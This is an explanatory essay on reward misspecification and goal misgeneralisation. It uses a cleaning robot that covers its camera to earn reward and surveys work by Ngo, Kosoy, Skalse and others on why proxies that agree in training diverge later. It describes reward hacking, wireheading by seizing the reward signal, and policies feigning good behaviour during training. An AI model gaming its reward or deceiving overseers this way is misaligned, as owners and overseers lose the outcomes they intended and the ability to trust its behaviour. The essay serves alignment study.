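# Proxy rewards that match the intended reward only in training, and whether a learner's inductive bias picks the intended one

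## Proxy rewards, generalisation and the argument in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Designers can seldom write a formula for exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, which gives the right score in the cases they have thought of. A proxy may match the intended reward in every training situation and still differ from it in later ones. The training data would be the same under either reward, so something other than the data must determine how the system behaves once the two differ.

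Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about whether a learner's inductive bias favours the intended reward. Some hope that a system trained on a flawed reward might still generalise as its designers meant it to. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thinks the bias favours the flawed reward, because learning algorithms are biased towards simple rules and the flawed reward is usually simpler than human preferences, which are complicated.

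### A robot that cleans for a camera

Suppose a robot has the job of cleaning a room. A camera on the ceiling films the floor and sends the picture to the robot, as its view of the room, and to a small program that looks for dirt in the picture. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every second in which the program finds no dirt, and 0 otherwise. This rule is the proxy reward, r_p. The owner wants a clean floor, with nothing broken or hidden along the way. The intended reward, r_t, is the function that ranks outcomes by that standard, though nobody has written it down as a formula. Many authors call it the "true reward".

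A policy is the rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action the robot could take. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training lets the robot act, compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the algorithm expected, and shifts the parameters accordingly. In the family of algorithms known as policy-gradient methods, the shift for a single action is roughly

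change in θ ∝ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and A, the advantage, is the amount by which the reward came out better than expected. If A is positive, the action becomes more likely in that situation, and if A is negative, less likely. The reward function comes into this formula only through A, and only for situations in which the robot has actually been. What the function would have given anywhere else has no effect on the parameters.

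The training domain, D, is the set of situations from which all the training data come. Suppose the owner trains the robot in rooms without furniture or rugs, with the lens out of reach. There the picture is free of dirt exactly when the floor is, so r_p(s) = r_t(s) for every situation s in D. The robot then works in a living room, where it can climb on a sofa and hang a cloth over the lens. The program detects no dirt in a black picture. Sweeping the room takes ten minutes, so it earns 3,000 points in an hour-long session. Hanging the cloth takes ten seconds and earns 3,590. If the owner scores the same hour by the seconds in which the floor is clean, sweeping earns 3,000 and hanging the cloth earns nothing. The living room is therefore a distinguishing situation, one in which different behaviour scores best under the proxy and under the intended reward.

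What the robot does there depends on how its training carries over. Many curves pass through the same few points on a graph, so a method for drawing curves has to prefer some of them to others. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data equally well. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture, the initial parameter values, the training algorithm and anything the network has learned beforehand.

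### Two kinds of failure and the line between them

The robot with the cloth earned a high reward but served its owner badly. Alignment researchers call it reward misspecification, or outer misalignment, when the training reward itself favours behaviour the designers do not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined the exploitation of such a reward as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended, and most people still use that definition. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled over the same blocks instead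 of finishing the race.

The case nearest to the cleaning robot comes from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who tried to train a simulated hand to grasp a ball. The reward came from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to supply the reward for training another system. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the human judges. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm can make this problem worse, since it may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a weaker algorithm would have missed.

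Goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, is a different failure, in which the system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo separated the two failures with a thought experiment in which a policy trains until it earns high reward, then runs in a different test environment without further training. He lists four possible outcomes, shown below with a last column added for the robot.

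| Behaviour in the test environment | Score by the original reward | Ngo's name for it | The robot in the living room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Not specified | Capability generalisation failure | It wedges itself under the first chair |
| Competent and desirable | Not specified | Aligned behaviour | It sweeps the floor and leaves the lens alone |
| Competent and undesirable | High | Outer alignment failure (reward misspecification) | It hangs a cloth over the lens |
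| Competent and undesirable | Low | Inner alignment failure (goal misgeneralisation) | It keeps the edges of the room spotless, because all the dirt in training lay along the walls, and ignores a spill in the middle that the camera shows plainly |

A robot that sweeps honestly when it could have used the cloth gives up 590 points. It fails to maximise the reward it was trained on, so one could call its behaviour a misgeneralisation that happens to suit the owner. Ngo rules this out by definition. He requires the behaviour in his last category to be undesirable, because he finds it strange to call a policy inner misaligned when it is aligned with human values overall. Other writers use the term for such cases, and the hope that Kosoy attacks is for this kind of robot.

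Ngo points out a weakness in the fourfold scheme: telling the third outcome from the fourth requires applying the original reward function to the new environment. That is easy when the two environments are much alike, as when a system trained to play Go against a computer meets a human opponent, or when the reward is very general, as with human evaluations. Under a large shift, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators. Suppose the owner sends the robot into the garden and it scrapes away the flower beds. If the original reward is the literal output of the program, which classes soil as dirt, the robot scores high and the fault lies in the specification. But the fault is misgeneralisation if the original reward is the program as any sensible person would adapt it for gardens, because the robot then scores low. Ngo cares most about large shifts, since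 the worrying systems are those that stay competent far from their training.

He therefore offers a second distinction, based on cause. A policy's behaviour in the test environment depends on the rewards it received in training and on how it generalises from them. The factors that determine how it generalises are often called inductive biases. A failure is outer if it is due mainly to incorrect training rewards, and inner if it is due mainly to inductive biases. One could make this more precise by asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and clearly inner if a strong bias would have persisted despite many corrections. Ngo expects outer failures to be more common when the test environment resembles the training environment, and inner failures to be more common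 when it does not.

The two tests classify the cloth differently. It is a case of misspecification by its score, since it earns almost the highest reward possible, but a case of inductive bias by its cause, since every reward the robot received in the bare rooms was correct and there is no data point to correct. Krakovna and colleagues use a broader definition that counts the choice of training environment as part of the specification, and on that definition the owner's mistake was to train in bare rooms. The two tests will always give different answers for a proxy that agrees with the intended reward throughout training, so it is easier to ask directly which behaviour the learner's bias favours.

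Ngo's remaining framings concern what goes on inside the policy rather than its behaviour. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with the value it assigns to those outcomes. A policy is misaligned if its final goals, which it values for their own sake, correlate poorly with human preferences. He gives three reasons to expect a strong bias towards such goals in very capable policies. First, a policy with almost any misaligned goal could earn full reward in training by acting deceptively. Second, a policy that can do many tasks can extend its goals to new ones in many ways, and designers have little control over how it does so. Third, a small gap between its goals and human preferences could lead it to pursue intermediate aims that are useful for almost any goal but that people would not want. His last framing, which he calls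 fairly speculative, covers systems that keep learning while in use. For these systems, it matters how quickly new feedback can change a goal compared with how quickly the system could cause a catastrophe.

Ngo treats reward tampering as a separate category. If the robot broke into the computer that runs the dirt-finding program and set the output to 1, it would receive the reward even though the program, run as written, would not have output 1. Most writers call this wireheading, which means obtaining reward by seizing or altering the signal that delivers it. Ngo expects only agents that are already misaligned to tamper with the physical implementation of a reward, because he considers it such a complex strategy.

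### Where the question arose

Kosoy made her argument in a discussion with Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, in the comments on a post by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) argues that several standard reasons for expecting an existential catastrophe from AI do not hold up. Turner published it on 5 March 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about alignment takes place. The exchange with Byrnes took place at least six months later, because Kosoy's first comment mentions that AI systems already undergo reinforcement learning on their chains of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI released its first model of that kind, o1, in September 2024.

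Turner first criticised a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and that such a system tends towards wireheading as it becomes more intelligent. Turner called this nonsense. In his account, reward is a tool that controls the strength of each parameter update, as in the formula above, and nothing in the formula makes the trained policy seek reward. He knew of no artificial system trained with reinforcement learning that intentionally sought to maximise reward.

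His second target was the counting argument, which holds that training will probably produce an AI that feigns good behaviour, because far more goals would lead an AI to feign good behaviour during training than to behave well sincerely. Turner, quoting at length from a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replied that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot generalise at all. For example, a network can learn four-digit addition from a sample of sums. Of all the functions that fit the sample, the share that gets even half of the remaining sums right is too small to compute with standard high-precision tools, yet trained networks do generalise to sums they have not seen. Counting functions therefore does not predict what training will find, because that requires knowing the inductive bias.

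Turner noted that some people appeal to simplicity to fill the gap, but said he would not address those arguments in the post. He restricted his case to language models with ordinary pretraining and light reinforcement learning from human feedback, and left out systems deliberately trained as autonomous agents.

Kosoy objected to the restriction because she reads Bostrom as describing a system that learns while in use and maximises long-term consequences. She granted that deep learning often produces a policy that falls short of the highest reward. But if a design would be misaligned even with perfect learning, she thought imperfect learning was very unlikely to make it aligned while leaving it highly capable. Byrnes replied that goal misgeneralisation could in principle cancel reward misspecification, and that a specific argument for such a cancellation is worth considering. The cancellation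 hope is that these two errors will cancel and leave the system with the goal its designers intended. Kosoy's answer to Byrnes addressed simplicity, which Turner had left aside.

### Kosoy's argument, premise by premise

Her answer is a few sentences long, and its steps separate into four premises.

1. The proxy reward r_p and the intended reward r_t agree on the domain D and come apart catastrophically outside it, and all the training data lie in D.
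2. Which of the two the system ends up with therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, and possibly also on luck.
3. Realistically, that bias is something like simplicity.
4. Human preferences are very complex, whereas a rule like "the reward is such-and-such bits in the input" is very simple.

The bias therefore favours the proxy. For the bias to cancel the original error, it would have to favour r_t, so on Kosoy's account the learner's way of generalising makes that error worse.

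When Kosoy speaks of an algorithm selecting a reward function, this need only mean that the robot behaves in the living room as a policy optimised for that function, r_p or r_t, would. The trained network need not contain a copy of either formula. The mention of luck allows for chance differences between training runs, such as the random starting values of the parameters, which might decide the outcome when the two functions are almost equally favoured.

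The simplicity bias in premise 3 is an inductive bias towards hypotheses with short descriptions. Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a given language, or given what the learner already knows. The cleaning robot's proxy, that no part of the picture counts as dirt, takes one line. A full statement of the owner's wishes would have to explain that crumbs are dirt and a half-finished jigsaw is not, that dust belongs in the bin and not under the rug, that an earring among the crumbs should go back on the table, and everything else the owner would mind.

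The rule in Kosoy's fourth premise is even shorter than the robot's r_p. It is about certain bits in the input, so it need not mention dirt or pictures and could refer only to the 1 or 0 that the program sends each second. In the bare rooms, this rule agrees with both r_p and r_t. Outside them, a robot that follows it could use the cloth to get reward, and could do even better by taking control of the computer that sends the number. So r_t has at least two shorter alternatives in this example, r_p and the rule that refers only to the signal.

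Kosoy adds that the first premise is "wildly optimistic", because it assumes the designers have a reward that makes no errors in training. Errors may occur even in the bare rooms. If the robot parks on a crumb, its body hides the crumb from the ceiling camera. The program then reports no dirt, so r_p is 1 although r_t is 0, and the training algorithm makes parking on crumbs more likely.

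## Why agreement in training leaves the reward undetermined

Suppose Kosoy's optimistic first premise holds, so that r_p and r_t give the same score in every bare room, even when the robot parks on a crumb. Her second premise is that inductive bias and perhaps luck then determine which of the two the learner picks. This follows almost immediately from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The same formula gives the amount of extra data needed to outweigh the bias, which is small if the data is of the right kind.

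### Odds before and after training

Imagine a learner that assigns a probability to every candidate reward function before it sees any data. These probabilities are its prior. A neural network does not store such a list, but its inductive bias has roughly the same effect. For two candidates, Bayes' rule is

P(r_p | data) / P(r_t | data) = [P(data | r_p) / P(data | r_t)] × [P(r_p) / P(r_t)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which compare the two rewards after training. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one reward predicts the data than the other. The last factor is the prior odds, which compare the two rewards before training.

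The data from the bare rooms consist of the robot's actions and the 1 or 0 it received each second. Both rewards predict the same 1s and 0s, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Training in a million more bare rooms would not change the odds, because each room multiplies them by 1.

A simplicity bias corresponds to a prior in which a reward with description length L has a probability proportional to 2^(−L), so that every additional bit halves it. With this prior, the odds after training are

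P(r_p | data) / P(r_t | data) = 2^(L(r_t) − L(r_p))

If the proxy takes 20 bits to describe and the intended reward takes 200 (both numbers are invented), the 180-bit gap makes the odds 2^180 to 1 in favour of the proxy, or about 1.5 × 10^54 to 1.

### How many labels would close the gap

Suppose the owner records the robot twice in the living room, once sweeping and once hanging the cloth over the lens, and asks a helper which recording shows the better job. The sweeping recording scores higher under the intended reward r_t but lower under the proxy r_p, so the helper's answer is a distinguishing label. If the helper errs at random 5% of the time, the answer "sweeping" has probability 0.95 under r_t and 0.05 under r_p. That answer gives a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1 for the intended reward, or log2(19) ≈ 4.25 bits of evidence.

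Dividing 180 by 4.25 gives a little over 42, so the owner needs 43 independent labels to close the gap if the helper answers every one correctly. After 42 labels, the proxy is still favored by about 3 to 1. The intended reward is favored by about 6 to 1 after 43 labels and by more than 2,000 to 1 after 45. Allowing for the helper's mistakes, each of which subtracts 4.25 bits, the average label is worth about 3.8 bits and the owner needs about 48 labels.

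The number of labels needed to overturn the odds grows in proportion to the gap in bits, whereas the odds grow exponentially. If the intended reward took 400 bits, the odds in favor of the proxy would be much higher, but 90 correct labels would still overturn them. A gap of a million bits would take about 235,000 labels. So a bias of this kind is decisive only when there are no data, or very few, that distinguish the two rewards. There are none in Kosoy's argument, because her first premise is that all the training data lie in D.

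The arithmetic assumes that the labels are independent and their errors are random. If the helper judges by the ceiling camera's picture, the cloth may fool the helper every time, and more such labels only add evidence for the proxy.

There are also other simple alternatives to r_t besides r_p. Suppose a patched proxy takes 35 bits and gives reward when no dirt shows in the picture and nothing covers the lens. It agrees with r_t about the cloth, so the 43 labels that eliminate r_p leave the patched proxy 165 bits ahead of r_t. To eliminate it as well, the owner needs labels from situations where it goes wrong, such as a room in which the robot can sweep dust under a rug. The 43 labels are therefore enough to eliminate only r_p, and the owner needs labels from every kind of situation in which some simple alternative departs from what the owner wants.

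### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

Theorists have studied the same problem in reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from human behaviour or judgements. A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. If the true reward is R\*, the learner sees f(R\*), which might be expert demonstrations or comparisons between pairs of behaviours. With unlimited data, a sensible learner settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = f(R\*). Often many rewards meet this condition, and the learner could settle on any of them.

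The cleaning robot fits this scheme even though its designers gave it a reward instead of asking it to infer one. Let f map a reward function to the training record it would produce in the bare rooms. Then f(r_p) = f(r_t).

This ambiguity is often harmless. Let g(R) be whatever one wants to compute from a learnt reward R, such as the best policy. If f(R1) = f(R2) always implies g(R1) = g(R2), the learner's choice among the candidates does not affect the result. To tell when this holds, one has to know which changes to a reward function do not affect behaviour.

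Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as R(s, a, s'), where s is the situation, a is the action and s' is the next situation. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. They prove that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of the following changes turns one into the other.

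- **Positive scaling.** Multiply every reward by the same positive number. Paying the robot 100 points per clean second instead of 1 has no effect on which policy is better.

- **Potential-based shaping.** Give each situation a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step. Suppose the potential is 10 while the robot holds its broom and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the broom then earns 9.9, holding it costs 0.1 per step, and putting it down costs 10. The discounted payments add up to zero however long the robot keeps the broom. In general, each step's γΦ(s') cancels against the −Φ(s) of the step after it, and only the potential of the starting situation remains. Every policy's total shifts by that same amount, so the ranking stays as it was.

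- **Redistribution over outcomes.** Change what the different outcomes of an action pay, but keep the action's average reward the same. If a stroke of the broom is equally likely to collect a crumb or scatter it, then paying 1 either way has the same effect as paying 2 for collecting and 0 for scattering. An outcome that never occurs does not enter the average, so its reward can be any number at all.

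r_p and r_t differ in the rewards they assign to outcomes that never occur in training. In the bare rooms, no action results in a covered lens. A reward function can therefore assign a covered lens 1, 0 or −1,000,000 and still rank every policy available in those rooms in the same order.

A weaker requirement is that two rewards have the same best policies. This permits more changes to the reward, because the ranking of all the other policies can vary. For example, two rewards might both rank careful sweeping first but differ on whether a robot that sweeps but breaks a vase ranks above one that never leaves its dock. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms do not always find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

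Skalse and Abate show that, as long as the environment stays the same, a learner can rank every policy correctly by watching an imperfect expert. This holds if the expert really does usually take the best action, and takes a worse one less often the more reward it would lose. The learner then recovers the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank the policies. An expert who never makes mistakes reveals the best policy but generally not the order of the rest.

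Comparisons between behaviours can also be more informative when human judges make mistakes. If judges make more mistakes on close calls, their error rate shows how much better one behaviour is than another, whereas error-free judgements show only which is better. For example, an owner's error-free ranking of a tidy room, a slightly messy room and a broken vase does not determine whether the owner would prefer a certain small mess to a 10% chance of breaking the vase.

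### What changes in a new environment

This reassurance does not apply to a robot that trains in one environment and works in another. Skalse and colleagues observe that if the situations the robot can reach differ greatly between the two environments, no guarantee is possible and the learnt reward "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm". This is almost the same as Kosoy's second premise, applied to reward learning.

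Much smaller differences can cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work likewise. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, the average reward is 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a dry grid, where the agent moves exactly as it intends, it would go right to maximise the first reward and left to maximise the second.

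Changing the discount factor, γ, can cause a similar problem when the reward has been shaped. In another of their examples, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at an intermediate place first. Whatever the original reward function, we can add 990 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second. If γ is 0.99, the later loss is discounted to 990 and the two changes cancel. If γ is 0.98, the loss is discounted to 980 and the detour gains 10 points. Larger changes in the same proportion can make the detour the best route, however low its return under the original reward.

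| Change made to the reward | Same environment | Actions have different effects | Different discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Ranking of policies unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Potential-based shaping | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change which policy is best |
| Redistribution over outcomes that occur in training | Unchanged | Can reverse the ranking | Unchanged |
| Any reward for outcomes that never occur in training | Unchanged | Can change the ranking once they do occur | Unchanged |

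Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, the greatest difference possible. They prove that if actions have even slightly different effects in the new environment, rewards that fit the same data can be a distance of 1 apart. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, except in environments where the agent's choices have no effect. For every true reward, some other reward fits the same data but differs greatly from it in the new environment. This result corrects their earlier presumption, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that a learner with slightly wrong assumptions about the environment would still arrive at a reward similar to the true one.

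These are worst cases, and the rival rewards in them are contrived. A reward that gives −1 for moving right and 2 for moving diagonally right takes longer to describe than one that just rewards moving right. A learner with a simplicity bias would reject it, correctly so if the designers intended the simpler rule. The same is true of a reward that adds 990 points in one place and subtracts 1,000 in another. A simplicity bias therefore protects against many bad generalisations, but not the cleaning robot's, because there the bad generalisation is the shorter rule.

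Designers can also restrict the learner to a smaller family of rewards. Skalse and Abate note that if the reward may depend on the situation and the action but not on the outcome, redistribution is no longer possible and the slippery-grid example no longer arises. This works only if the true reward also belongs to the smaller family. It would not help with the cloth, because a covered lens is a situation that never came up in training, and even a reward based on situations alone could assign it any value.

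Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity about the reward when each can rule out rewards that the other cannot. They find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so the owner would gain little by collecting demonstrations as well as comparisons from the bare rooms. They suggest combining data from several environments instead. For the cleaning robot, this means putting a sofa and a cloth in some of the training rooms, so that the training data no longer all lie in D.

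### Why no bias can work for every true reward

One might hope to find a better inductive bias, one that always picks the right reward from those that fit. Skalse and Abate prove that no such bias exists if it has to work for every true reward. They define an inductive bias for a data source f as a function I that takes any possible data x and returns a reward that fits it, so that f(I(x)) = x. The learner's final reward is then I(f(R\*)). The bias succeeds if, for every possible true reward R\*,

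g(I(f(R\*))) = g(R\*)

where g is again whatever one wants to compute from the reward. Their theorem is that a bias succeeds in this sense if and only if the ambiguity was harmless to begin with, which means that any two rewards with the same data already gave the same g. Whether I prefers short descriptions, long ones or anything else has no bearing on the result.

Suppose R1 and R2 produce the same data, x. The learner receives only x, so it returns the same reward, I(x), whichever is true. Success when R1 is true requires g(I(x)) = g(R1), and success when R2 is true requires g(I(x)) = g(R2). The learner can therefore succeed in both cases only if g(R1) = g(R2).

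Suppose two owners train their robots in bare rooms. One wants a clean floor. The other is testing the camera and wants a picture free of dirt by any means, including hanging a cloth in front of the lens. The robots go through identical training and come out identical. If they sweep in the living room, they disappoint the owner testing the camera, and if they hang the cloth, they disappoint the owner who wants a clean floor.

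Randomness does not solve the problem either. If chance differences between training runs make a robot sweep with probability q, it serves the first owner with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so it serves at least one of them with probability at most one half.

When errors come in degrees, a learner can do slightly better by compromising. If two rewards it can't distinguish are a distance δ apart, it could choose one halfway between them and be off by δ/2 whichever is intended. Skalse and Abate show that no bias can reduce the worst error below half the greatest distance between rewards that fit the same data. After the environment changes, that distance can be 1, the maximum, and the worst error is then still at least about 1/2.

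Skalse and Abate's theorem bears on an influential proposal by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, they proposed training agents with reward models built from a user's feedback. They argued that given the right data and a reward model that generalises correctly, the system should learn the "correct" reward, and the various problems of specification should disappear. In support, they noted that if acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function would produce it. This is true, but that function may be one of many that fit the feedback. They also claimed that the approach works whatever the user's preferences are, provided there is enough feedback. The theorem implies that an approach that must work for any preferences cannot rely on inductive bias at all, so the feedback has to include distinguishing situations. Their proposal allows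 for some, because the user keeps giving feedback during training and so can correct the agent in situations it reaches.

### When a bias does help

The theorem implies that inductive bias does not affect whether a learner can succeed for every conceivable true reward. But designers only need the learner to succeed for their intended reward, or at most for a range of plausible ones. When the training data can't distinguish the intended reward from others, the learner's bias determines whether it picks the intended one.

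Skalse and Abate considered this case in their 2023 paper. Suppose the true reward belongs to some class of likely rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the learner always picks a reward from that class if one fits the data. Suppose also that any two rewards in the class that fit the same data are equivalent for the purpose at hand. Then the learner ends up with a reward equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Their example is sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. If the true reward is probably sparse and the learner looks for a sparse reward, the data only need to distinguish sparse rewards from one another. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate add the example of rewards with low complexity, the case that matters for Kosoy.

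A simplicity bias gives the cleaning robot's owner no such guarantee. In the invented example from earlier, the proxy is 20 bits long and the intended reward is 200. If the learner favours rewards of up to 50 bits, the class of favoured rewards contains the proxy but not the intended reward. If the limit is 200 bits, the class contains both, but the data from the bare rooms do not distinguish them. No limit on length alone can include the intended reward and exclude a shorter proxy.

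The owner would need a class that includes r_t and excludes r_p for some reason other than length, such as the class of things people want when they buy a cleaning robot. Anyone who knows a little about people would think the owner is far more likely to want a clean floor than a clean picture, even without seeing any labels from a living room. The figure of 2^180 to 1 would be a sensible estimate only if what owners want were determined by drawing short descriptions at random. A learner that starts with knowledge of what people want has different prior odds, but the data from the bare rooms doesn't change those odds either.

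## Whether a proxy can agree with the intended reward throughout training

Kosoy's first premise is that the designers have a reward that makes no mistakes anywhere in the training domain, D. She doubts that real designers could produce one. Whether they could depends on what counts as agreement between two rewards. Researchers use several standards, and a proxy can meet one while failing another badly.

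### Four kinds of agreement

Kosoy's premise requires the two rewards to have equal values on D. Another standard is that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A third is correlation under a reference policy, which means that the two rewards tend to rise and fall together in the situations that some existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving, leads to. A fourth is low average error, which means that the gap between r_p and r_t is small when averaged over the training data.

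Suppose the cleaning robot makes a single choice in each session, and the owner has records of 1,000 sessions under its factory program, which serves as the reference policy. The owner considers three proxies. One is double the intended reward, one is higher when the robot finishes quickly, and one is based on what the camera shows.

| | Sessions | Intended reward | Doubled proxy | Hasty proxy | Camera proxy |
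|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps carefully | 500 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Sweeps quickly | 300 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Stays in its dock | 199 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hangs the cloth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average error | | | 7.4 | 1.1 | 0.012 |
| Correlation with intended reward | | | 1 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| Intended reward of the top-scoring behaviour | | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The doubled proxy has by far the largest average error, yet it ranks every policy correctly and does no harm. The camera proxy has the smallest error, but a robot that maximises it leaves the floor dirty. The hasty proxy ranks the two kinds of sweeping in the wrong order, but a robot that maximises it still earns 8, more than the factory program's average of 7.4.

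Without the one session with the cloth, the camera proxy would equal the intended reward on D, with an average error of zero and a correlation of exactly 1. A robot that maximised the proxy would still hang the cloth, because equal values on D guarantee a correct ranking only for policies that stay inside D.

### Why almost no proxy is unhackable

A proxy that ranked every policy correctly would be safe to optimise, but it would be little more than a rescaled version of the intended reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied a weaker requirement. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected total reward under one and lower it under the other. An unhackable proxy may give two policies the same value when the intended reward ranks one higher, but it never reverses their order.

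Their example is also a cleaning robot. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

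Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen gives 0.6 to a robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and 0.5 to one that cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always. The owner would score them 0.6 and 1.5.

This happens in every environment with finitely many situations and actions, for a geometric reason. A policy's expected total is

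J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all situations and actions, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in situation s. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and a reward function picks out a direction in which the total rises. If two rewards pick out different directions, some small step goes uphill for one and downhill for the other. When the permitted policies include all small variations on some policy, that step leads to another permitted policy, so the pair is hackable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that on any such set of policies, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward does not help, since those policies have small variations too.

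Unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward exist for finite lists of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one straight line. The result is of little use for neural networks because their action probabilities vary continuously.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every reversal, including one where a policy with a low proxy score would do enormous good but is very unlikely to be learned, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. The hasty proxy is hackable and still improves on the factory program. Nearly every proxy is hackable by this definition, so hackability is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

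### Correlated proxies and the cost of leaving familiar behaviour

According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), designers choose a proxy by picturing typical behaviour and finding a reward that tracks their aim within it. Average speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. But in a traffic simulator, autonomous cars that learnt to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

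Their definition compares the two rewards under a base policy, which plays the part of the reference policy above. A proxy has correlation ρ with the true reward if

E[ (r_p − m_p)/σ_p · (r_t − m_t)/σ_t ] = ρ, with ρ > 0

where the average E is over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward over them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. On this definition the camera proxy leads to hacking and the hasty proxy does not.

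They then prove a lower bound on the true reward of any policy π:

[J(π, r_t) − J(base, r_t)] / σ_t ≥ (1/ρ) · ( [J(π, r_p) − J(base, r_p)] / σ_p − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

Here J is the average reward under a policy, with later rewards discounted. χ² measures how far π's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, is from the base policy's. It equals π's share divided by the base policy's share, minus 1, averaged over what π does.

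Hanging the cloth every time has χ² = 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, because the factory program did it once in 1,000 sessions. Sweeping carefully every time has χ² = 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. Under the bound for the camera proxy, the cloth can lower the intended reward by at most 7.42, and careful sweeping must raise it by at least 2.22. The actual changes are a drop of 7.4 and a rise of 2.6. The designers can use the bound in training by subtracting a penalty of σ_p · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² from the proxy reward, which is a form of regularisation. The cloth scored higher before the penalty, but with it careful sweeping scores 9.62 and the cloth 0.03.

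In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the worst reward consistent with the correlation. Their version of the bound gives a loss of exactly 7.4 for the cloth. Neither bound covers a policy that does something the base policy never does, and Liu and colleagues note that the true reward for such behaviour could be arbitrarily bad.

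That gap matters for Kosoy's premise because if the proxy equals the intended reward on D, then ρ = 1 and the factor √(1 − ρ²) is zero. A designer who measured the correlation in the bare rooms would conclude that the robot needed no penalty, and nothing would then stop it from hanging the cloth in the living room.

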